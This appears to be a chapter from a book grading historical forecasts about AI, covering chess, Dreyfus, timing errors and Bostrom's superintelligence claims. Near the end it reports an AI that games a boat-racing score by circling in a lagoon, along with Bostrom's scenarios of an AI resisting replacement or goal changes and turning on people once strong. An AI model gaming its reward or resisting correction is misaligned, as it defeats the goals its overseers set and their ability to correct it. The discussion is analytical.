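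IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through possible moves, without general intelligence. A search program tries every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a set depth. It scores each final position, then works backwards on the assumption that both sides will choose their best moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each side produces 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning saves work by abandoning a move as soon as the program finds a reply that makes it worse than another move already examined. If the program always examines the best moves first, it can look about twice as far ahead with the same effort.

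Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* says that Deep Blue rated moves using the expertise of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and a guide to openings. Moravec attributes forty years of progress in computer chess to a few good ideas, better stored openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could examine. He estimates that Deep Blue's special chips made it about three thousand times as powerful at chess as its general-purpose processors were at anything else.

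Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in 1997, so Hofstadter's guess was false. Like Hofstadter, Kasparov took good chess as evidence of a mind. He had seen a spark of human intelligence in one of Deep Blue's moves, but the program had picked that move at random after failing to settle on a best one.

Some specialists had expected this kind of program to win. *ComputerChess History*, written after Kasparov beat the earlier machine Deep Thought, predicted that fast hardware and sophisticated software together would eventually defeat him.

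The best defence of Hofstadter comes from Ernest Davis, who later wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis considered the prediction thoroughly disproved even before the 1997 match, but he thought Hofstadter was right about the deeper importance of stepping outside a problem and thinking about it from a higher level. Deep Blue couldn't have told anyone whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, and Kasparov had won their first match, in 1996, by finding and exploiting the program's weaknesses. Kasparov lost the rematch, so his win no longer served as an example. Davis had allowed for this, and said that a reasoner who could think this way would still be far more adaptable than one who couldn't.

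Hofstadter was slower to change his view of AI than his view of chess. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, his response to Deep Blue's success was "so what?", because it revealed nothing about how people play. The complaint was scientifically reasonable, but his prediction had been about what a winning program would be like. His former student Melanie Mitchell reports that he admitted at a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

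Music had upset Hofstadter more. He wrote in 1979 that a program would need emotions like ours before it could compose anything beautiful. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program EMI wrote pieces in the style of Chopin by recombining patterns from existing works. When Hofstadter lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played one of these pieces and a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the music faculty thought EMI's piece was the real Chopin.

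In 2023 Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years even to approach human intelligence, and had never imagined that they would overtake it (Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*). He was especially surprised that a language model could do so well when signals pass through its network in only one direction. His description leaves out a loop, because each word fragment the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) found him still frightened. Around 1993 Hofstadter wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" He later changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to make it 2033.

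Language models have since reversed his example. They can discuss poetry, but *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a July 2026 note on the ChessBench benchmark, rates their chess as barely novice level. A model that can write software could write a chess program and win with that, but it would then be using Deep Blue's method.

### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and expanded the attack into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people don't usually act by following rules, even unconsciously. They notice what matters in a situation and respond to it, using skills learned through having a body and living among other people. A program had only the facts and rules somebody had written down, and would need further rules to decide which applied.

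In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good automatic translation would require an impossible amount of stored knowledge. His example was the sentence "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that "pen" here means a child's playpen because a box won't fit inside a writing pen.

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient". He identified the importance of context and unconscious recognition. He also expected the optimism of 1965 to fade as earlier waves had, after early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He was often right for the right reasons. The builders of expert systems and Cyc later kept running into the exceptions and background knowledge he had described, which also supports him.

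Hubert Dreyfus's mistake was to treat the limits of the programs of his time as the limits of digital computers. In 1965 he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that in the long run researchers should think about machines that weren't digital. In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought computers could handle fixed associations and simple formal problems, but expected only limited success with complex formal ones, such as chess. He expected digital computers to fail at the last group, which included translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns and solving open-ended problems that need insight.

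They now do the first two routinely, and the proofs of 2026 are hard to describe without some word like "insight". Dreyfus had also mocked the weak chess programs of the early 1960s, but in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt and others.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues reject this because the 1965 report strongly suggests a limit. A better defence is that neural networks, which learn from examples, are much closer to his account of skill than to the programs he attacked. Dreyfus later considered them more promising than symbolic AI. But they still refute his forecast because they run on digital computers, even though they support his diagnosis of what was wrong with the earlier programs.

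Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965 would have been justified in doubting Dreyfus, because he was a philosopher with no background in computing who contradicted nearly everyone who had one, and outsiders who do that are usually wrong. Even so, they conclude that the experts should at least have treated his view as possible and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI whom they quote, thought researchers might have acted on some of the criticisms much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

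### Four later sceptics

Joseph Weizenbaum's main claim in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was that computers ought not to do certain jobs, whether or not they could, so it can't be graded as a forecast. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was alarmed when people confided in it and psychiatrists proposed automated therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did. That result doesn't settle Weizenbaum's objection, which was that a machine can't share a patient's human experience.

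He did make a testable claim about speech recognition. He expected it to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford it. He thought they would use it to monitor telephone calls. He was wrong about the cost, since phones now include it at no extra charge. He also thought it would not help with any pressing human problem, but deaf people use live captions every day. He was right that it would make mass surveillance easier.

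In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would not take over from people. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could do the same. A race that March seemed to support their view. Fifteen driverless vehicles set off on a desert course for a prize from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and none got further than about seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the following year.

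Waymo's driverless taxis now turn left across traffic every day. By Brooks's account, the company was operating in five American cities at the end of 2025 and had promised five more in 2026. People in a control centre still help cars that get stuck by looking through their cameras and telling them what to do, which observers believe happens every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and so many requested confirmation at once that stationary taxis blocked junctions.

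Even with that help taken into account, Levy and Murnane were wrong if they meant that driving in traffic would remain human work. But their exact words have held up, because nobody discovered a complete set of rules for turning left. Engineers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of driving and used hand-written rules for only part of the job. Levy and Murnane wrongly assumed that computers couldn't do a task without known rules.

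Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argued that nobody had a theory of how to program abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for guessing at an explanation. Deduction applies a known rule to conclude from rain that the street is wet. Induction finds such a rule in many cases. Abduction works back from a wet street to rain, or to a burst pipe if the sky is clear and only one side of the road is wet. Larson argued that symbolic AI could do deduction and machine learning could do induction, but that abduction couldn't be reduced to the other two. He therefore saw no path from existing methods to general intelligence.

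Language models now guess at explanations all the time. A coding agent that finds a program failing will suggest a cause, test it and try another if the first was wrong. Judged by behaviour, Larson's claim that existing methods could not do this is false. He can still reply, correctly, that nobody has a theory of abduction, but engineers trained models to do it without one. His case is stronger on open-ended research, where Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. He also never said that machine intelligence was impossible in principle.

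Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith did say so, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument has three main steps:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, which keeps changing and depends heavily on its surroundings.
2. Nobody can write mathematics that models such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does.
3. A computer can run only what mathematics can express, so no computer can equal human intelligence.

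The second step is plausible if it means that nobody can predict exactly what a particular brain will do, just as nobody can predict the weather exactly a month ahead. But the argument fails if a machine can match what people achieve without reproducing the system that achieves it, as an aeroplane flies without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program trained on past examples will fail in situations unlike any of them, which are common in human life. That is a serious worry about reliability, but models have since proved theorems whose proofs were not in their training data.

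One of Landgrebe and Smith's chapters argued that machines would not master human language. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character. Landgrebe and Smith's second edition, also published in 2025, kept the title and central claim. They can fairly say that five minutes of small talk is not mastery of language in every situation, and by that standard their claim is still open. But a reader in 2022 would probably have expected their mathematical argument to rule out more than it has.

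### "Not by this method", "not soon" and "never"

These authors made three kinds of negative claim, sometimes in the same book. "Not by this method" rules out one way of building a machine, "not soon" rules out success before a certain date, and "never" rules out every method for all time.

| Claim | Kind | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: hand-written rules won't capture everyday human skill | Not by this method | True so far |
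| Levy and Murnane: nobody will find the rules for driving in traffic | Not by this method | True so far |
| Larson: existing methods can't guess at explanations | Not by this method | False, judged by behaviour |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major American city before 2032 | Not soon | False, unless remote help disqualifies them |
| Brooks, 2025: robot hands will stay far worse than human ones until after 2036 | Not soon | Open |
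| Dreyfus: digital computers can't translate ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns | Never | False |
| Landgrebe and Smith: computers can't equal human intelligence | Never | Open, with much of the supporting case weakened |

Brooks, who grades his own forecasts every January, accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like the one he didn't expect until 2032. He withholds full credit because the cars rely on remote helpers. That is a reasonable objection, since "driverless" in 2018 meant that a car needed no human help. But a passenger would call the taxi driverless, and a grader who refused to let Kurzweil count a printer as a computer carried on the body should be just as strict with Brooks.

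Claims that a particular method would fail have held up best, though seven claims chosen for their interest can't give a general success rate. The comparison is also unfair to claims of "never", since no deadline can confirm them and they can be disproved at any time. The claims about methods succeeded because the methods already existed and could be examined. Dreyfus could see how symbolic programs failed and explain why more rules would lead to more exceptions. A claim of "never" also has to cover methods that haven't been invented, which nobody can examine. Penrose tried to cover them with mathematics, as did Landgrebe and Smith, but both arguments needed a doubtful step to get from the mathematics to real machines.

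Larson's failure shows that naming the method being ruled out is not enough, because the broader the method, the closer the claim comes to "never". Hand-written rules were fairly specific, but "induction" covered anything people might do with data, including training methods that appeared after he wrote. Marcus and Davis had the same trouble with deep learning.

### When one task stands in for intelligence

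In people, abilities usually come together. Someone who plays chess like Kasparov can also hold a conversation and find the way home, so we naturally treat skill at chess as a sign of other abilities. In machines, engineers can build these abilities separately. A sign of this error in a book is the claim that "a machine that could do this would have to be truly intelligent", where "this" is a task the author finds impressive in people. The author needs to explain why no narrower method would work. Hofstadter had good evidence about how people play chess but none that a machine had to play the same way.

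Optimists make the opposite mistake when they see a machine do one hard thing and expect machines to do all the others. Narayanan complains that AI researchers take success at chess and other closed problems as a sign that machines will soon be superhuman at running companies or governments. Similarly, an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP is very good evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but weak evidence about whether a robot will be able to change a bed.

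An everyday task can also be a misleading test. The headline of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls doing the laundry "the real test" for humanoids. Laundry is a better test of useful hands than boxing, but a company could pass it with a machine that only folds shirts.

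## Errors about timing

Moravec predicted that robots would cook gourmet meals by 2010. If someone eventually builds such a robot, he will have been wrong only about the date. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Since 2012 people have been able to cite data in support of it, but some of the best-known conclusions from those data are mistaken.

### Always twenty years away

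Wang and Potter collected 257 predictions, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He had to interpret other phrases, such as "during this century", which might mean a range or a deadline.

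The forecasters disagreed widely. Seven chose years after 2100, and the remaining predictions had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 26 years. Armstrong and colleagues saw no sign that the predictions were converging. But over a third of them placed AI 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. One popular explanation is that this distance is convenient for forecasters, because a technology twenty years off is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers.

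The cluster doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were bad. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 was for 2030 and may turn out to be right.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones, because fifteen of the predictions had already failed and the predicted waits in those fifteen looked much like the waits in the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* disputes this inference. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predicted AI in ten years, ten in twenty and ten in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, all thirty ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only twenty of the twenty-year forecasts and ten of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of the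 total. So if forecasters keep choosing the same waits, the failed forecasts should have shorter waits on average than the whole set. If the waits look the same, later forecasters must have been choosing different waits from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

A direct comparison found that people predicted similar waits for machine minds before and after 2000, which gives little reason to trust recent forecasts more than older ones. If forecasters keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass, they may not be learning much from events.

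### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They repeated it in 2014 with ÓhÉigeartaigh. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that nobody had compared the two groups.

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column headed "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a forecaster had arrived at a date. The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. An expert who gave an argument or built a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others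 appeared in both groups.

In a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data and that the meaning of his codes was later misunderstood. The error stood for four years, and Grace could find it only because Sotala and Armstrong had published their data.

AI Impacts had also cleaned up the collection, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65 forecasts. It then sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with a broad range of human abilities, from other AI researchers. Armstrong used the same groups in a new analysis that Grace published with her correction.

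| Group | Median date, in forecasts since 2000 | Share predicting a wait of 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' medians differ, but only six futurists and six "others" had made forecasts since 2000, so a few more names could easily change the medians for those two groups. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to go into AGI research, so the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher may reflect who chose the field rather than what they learned there. The table also doesn't show which group was most accurate, because none of the four median dates has arrived.

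### Dates within a lifetime

Perhaps forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. It holds that people expect an exciting technology to arrive just before they die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would transfer their minds to computers. Brooks told Kelly that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

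Moravec and Kurzweil seem to fit the law. Both turn 80 in 2028, forty years after *Mind Children* and a year before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. But Moravec was 39 when he wrote the book, and anyone that age who predicts a forty-year wait will fit the law, whatever their reasons.

Larger samples count against the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts tested the correlation between forecasters' ages and the waits they predicted. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would tend to predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten, so the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017, which is practically no relationship.

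The law might still apply to forecasts of mind transfer, since mind transfer would save the forecaster from death and human-level AI might not. The only evidence is the survey that nobody kept. The most literal example for AI is Minsky's 1961 remark, which Muehlhauser reproduces, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Minsky died in 2016, but because he wrote "may", a grader can't mark him wrong.

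### How late were they?

The lateness factor is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, so forecasts of different lengths can be compared. The table below includes several claims from sources other than books because they are among the clearest that give a date.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a computer after five minutes of conversation. Simon published his 1957 predictions the next year with his colleague Allen Newell, including one that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, guessed in 1962 that by 1978 people would be able to hand the hardest problems of science to machines. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before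 a computer beat people at Go.

| Claim | Predicted wait, in years | Actual wait, in years | Lateness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: questioners often mistake a computer for a person | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is chess champion | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer finds and proves an important theorem | 10 | 38 or 68 | 3.8 or 6.8 |
| Good, 1962: machines take over the hardest science | 16 | More than 64 | At least 4 |
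| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 20 | More than 61 | At least 3 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI is substantially solved "within a generation" | 25 to 30 | At least 59 | At least 2 |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million computer does ten trillion operations a second | 22 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the chess champion | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats people at Go | 100 | 19 | 0.2 |

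Several of these factors depend on which dates are used. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A grader who considers that theorem too minor to be "important" could use the proofs of 2026 instead, which would raise the factor from 3.8 to 6.8. Counting from Simon's talk in 1957 would give the chess claim a factor of 4. Muehlhauser dates the sentence about human work to 1960, which would raise its minimum factor from about 3.1 to 3.3. People usually quote Kurzweil's chess forecast as "by the year 2000", but he has since given the date as 1998, which would make the factor 0.9.

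The wording of a forecast also affects how its timing is graded. AI Impacts points out that someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "within about 100 years", but Armstrong's midpoint rule could place the two estimates fifty years apart. Moravec and Kurzweil both gave deadlines, so a factor of 0.7 means that their claims came true early, and a grader shouldn't count it as an error. Hut's forecast was much too late, though he hedged it with "may".

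Writers in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to gain general ability far too soon, whereas some forecasts about hardware came true early. Turing predicted in one sentence that computers would hold conversations and that they would have a memory of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had roughly that much by 2000, but nobody knew how to make them converse. The programs that eventually could converse needed far more memory.

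Good kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far surpassing every human intellect would be built before the end of the century. In 1970 his date for such a machine was 1994, give or take ten years. He was right to give ranges and to change his mind as the evidence came in. But over those eleven years his central date moved about fifteen years later, so the expected wait grew from twenty years to twenty-four. All the dates he gave have now passed.

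### Forecasts that aren't due yet

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and 27 of the 30 years have passed. If the claim is still unfulfilled, its lateness factor is at least 0.9, which does not show whether it will be late. A grader should list it as open and decide how to test it now, while the outcome is still uncertain.

Kurzweil and his opponent, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, agreed on detailed rules for their bet on the Turing test. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours interviewing each of three people. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and must also rank well against the people. The five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well are far from meeting those conditions, but they make Kurzweil's side of the bet look much better than it did in 1999.

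Claims whose deadlines haven't passed can distort a hit rate. If an author says that something will happen by 2030, a grader can mark the claim true as soon as it happens but can't mark it false until 2030 is over. The prediction of a $1,000 computer in *Mind Children* came true in 2017, thirteen years before its deadline, while a similar claim that was going to fail would still be undecided. Counting every claim decided so far therefore favours the author. Graders can avoid this by counting only claims whose deadlines have passed, including those that came true early, and reporting the rest separately.

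Comparing authors on timing may still be unfair. An author who predicts AI in fifteen years and one who predicts it in eighty may be equally wrong, but the first can be proved wrong sixty-five years sooner. Graders should therefore compare forecasts with similar time horizons. A writer whose only date is 2100 has no track record on timing yet.

### Effort and insight

Simon and Kurzweil both predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion, but only Kurzweil came close. Chess programs had been improving fairly steadily for decades as computers got faster, and he extended the trend. When Simon made his forecast, programs could barely play a full game.

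Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that people can reach with enough work and money ("grind") from goals that need a new idea ("insight"). People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Video games often come out late but seldom extremely late, even though making one takes a lot of creative work. Managers can estimate the length of other people's projects quite well, but not their own. Moore's law may be the best example, because it averages the work of thousands of engineers, so one person's bad year has little effect.

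Predicting when an insight will come is much harder. Mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. A forecaster of machine minds may not know which ideas are missing. The timing would be less uncertain if any of several ideas would be enough, but the forecaster would need some reason to believe that.

Moravec's forecasts of computing prices depended on effort alone, and they did well. His robot forecasts, which also assumed that programmers would know how to use the computing power, have done much worse. McCarthy estimated the mix of insight and effort in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take five to 500 years. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but it reflected what anyone knew more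 fairly than Simon's forecast of twenty years.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrated how hard it is to date an insight by asking in 2014 how anyone would predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

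Somebody whose best guess is 2035 may still give 2026 a reasonable chance, so one surprise can't show that those forecasters were badly calibrated. It does support the advice to put wide margins around any date that depends on a new idea. This idea came earlier than expected, whereas the ones Simon and Good were waiting for did not arrive in the time they expected.

The proof also blurs the distinction between insight and grind, because OpenAI's use of thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem looks a lot like grind. If companies can get mathematical ideas by using more computing power, it may become easier to schedule solutions to some problems that used to need a rare insight. So far, though, nobody has shown that they can predict which problem will be solved next or how much computing it will take.

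### How many forecasts are there, really?

These patterns may rest on very little independent evidence. Muehlhauser showed that most of the 65 forecasts came from three groups of people. He found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. The table of lateness factors has the same weakness. Three of its nine rows come from Simon, and when Minsky made his optimistic remark in 1961, he said he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him.

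The objection defeats any general rule that machine minds take three or four times as long as people predict. Most of the large factors come from one small circle that shared an assumption about how hard the problem was, so they count as little more than one observation. But Simon, Good and Minsky each gave a date or a period that was too early, and their contact with one another doesn't change that.

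In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 computer scientists in or near the field. About 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years and 42 per cent later. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, though AI Impacts warns that this is only approximate because the survey seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years. If no such machine exists yet, the lateness factor is at least 1.1, far better than that of the famous forecasts of the time. The typical researcher was evidently much more cautious than the people whose predictions we still quote.

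All six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' collection gave waits of less than thirty years, the median wait for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 64.

The gap between published forecasts and surveys shrank, but in more recent data surveys still tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that publication biases shift the median published date by less than ten years. That is too little to explain an error like Simon's, so his forecast must have been unusually optimistic even for someone who wanted to publish one.

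### A round number of decades

A forecast of "within twenty years", "within a generation" or "within fifty years" is easy to write, but if the author names nothing that should happen along the way, it is hard to check until it is too late to matter. Simon named no such events in his 1965 forecast, so readers in 1975 could not tell whether it was on course. Round numbers are reasonable in themselves, since nobody can know whether a machine will arrive in 19 years or 21.

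Moravec did better because he dated an intermediate step. He expected universal robots by 2010 and human-level intelligence by 2040, so anyone who looked for the robots in 2010 could see that the schedule was slipping thirty years before the final date. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, after which building the equivalent of a baby, and then of a baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of money. But he dated only the last stage, so a reader in 1970 couldn't tell whether the lizard stage was behind schedule.

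Minsky once offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A reader can test any long forecast by asking what its author expects to see at the halfway point.

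## Errors about consequences and danger

Most forecasts of what machines will do to people assume that machines first reach a certain level of ability. Nobody can judge several of the best-known warnings yet, because no machine has reached that level, but some of the oldest warnings are about machines that already exist.

### Wishes granted to the letter

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". Mr White wishes on a magic paw for £200, then learns that his son has died in an accident at work and that the employer will pay £200 in compensation. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. He warned that if an army trained a machine on war games and defined victory carelessly, the machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side.

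He was right about machines that learn by maximising a score. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles there, while the boat crashed and caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

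The warning applies much less well to everyday instructions. A chatbot asked to make an email as short as possible doesn't return a blank page. Wiener assumed that people would give learning machines their goals in a precise form, such as the rules of a game, and in 1964 he had no reason to expect machines trained on enough text to interpret vague requests.

### Work and retirement

Wiener's forecast about jobs was worse. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he guessed that automatic machinery would take ten to twenty years to become established, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". At the worst of that depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job. His twenty years ended in 1970, after a decade in which American unemployment averaged about 5 per cent. Factories had automated a great deal by then, so his main mistake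 was about the effect on employment. He gave too little weight to the new jobs that people would find.

Jeremy Rifkin repeated the forecast in *The End of Work* (1995), where he wrote that a nearly workerless world was approaching. American unemployment was 5.6 per cent that year. In November 2026 it was 4.0 per cent, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman does think AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centres have added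 319,000 construction jobs above the trend.

These figures rule out any forecast that the United States would have mass unemployment by now. They are much weaker evidence about a world with machine minds, because present systems can't do most physical work and still fail at much office work. Simon's 1965 forecast that people would keep some jobs is also untested, because the machines he was writing about have not been built. That forecast covers only whether some work will remain, not whether it will pay enough to live on. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, illustrates this point with horses. The United States had about 26 million of them in 1915 and two million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars had made most of them worth less than their feed.

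In *Robot*, Moravec predicted that the whole human race would retire. Fully automated companies would out-compete any firm with human staff. Governments would tax these companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to zero. He didn't expect human-level robots until about 2040, so the prediction can't be judged yet. But it depends on robot companies obeying tax law, and his later doubts about controlling neural networks weaken that assumption.

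### How firmly Bostrom put his claims

Bostrom hedged nearly everything in *Superintelligence*, though people often cite it as a prediction of doom. He wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and that he was not arguing that a breakthrough was near. He defined superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields, and thought it "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. He was more confident that if people built one with unfriendly goals, it would stop them from replacing it or changing those goals, so they would probably get only one chance.

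| Claim | How Bostrom put it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several routes lead to superintelligence, and AI will probably get there first | AI first is "fairly likely" | AI is far ahead |
| Machines will go from human level to far beyond it quickly | A slow take-off "cannot be excluded" | Open |
| One project will gain a decisive lead | Depends on the speed of the take-off | Hasn't happened, but open |
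| An AI will behave well while weak and turn on people once strong | Something that could happen | Open, though some of the ingredients exist |
| Nobody can write human values into a machine by hand | Firm | True so far, but developers found a way round it |
| Getting a machine to act on human values is difficult | Firm | Open, with partial successes |

### Routes and speed

Besides AI, Bostrom considered four other paths to superintelligence: brain emulation, selecting embryos for intelligence, connecting brains to computers, and organising groups better. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation also from 2014, he wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first. In the book he leaned towards AI, while Hanson expected brain emulation. Bostrom thought that partial knowledge of the brain might give AI designers a short cut, and this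 reason has held up less well than his choice of AI. He also called repeated embryo selection especially promising, but it has not yet produced people of exceptional intelligence.

For the speed of the take-off, Bostrom used a simple equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of further improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply most of the effort (O). After what Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so O grows along with its intelligence (I). The rate of progress then depends on the difficulty (R). If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in O, and progress continues at a steady pace. If R falls, growth is faster than exponential. The equation makes the disagreement clear, but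 a reader needs evidence about R to make a forecast with it.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collected three objections. Hanson argued that intelligence is a large collection of separate mental skills, so it can't be improved in a single place and no project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI might run into a wall of complexity, leaving computers about as clever as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

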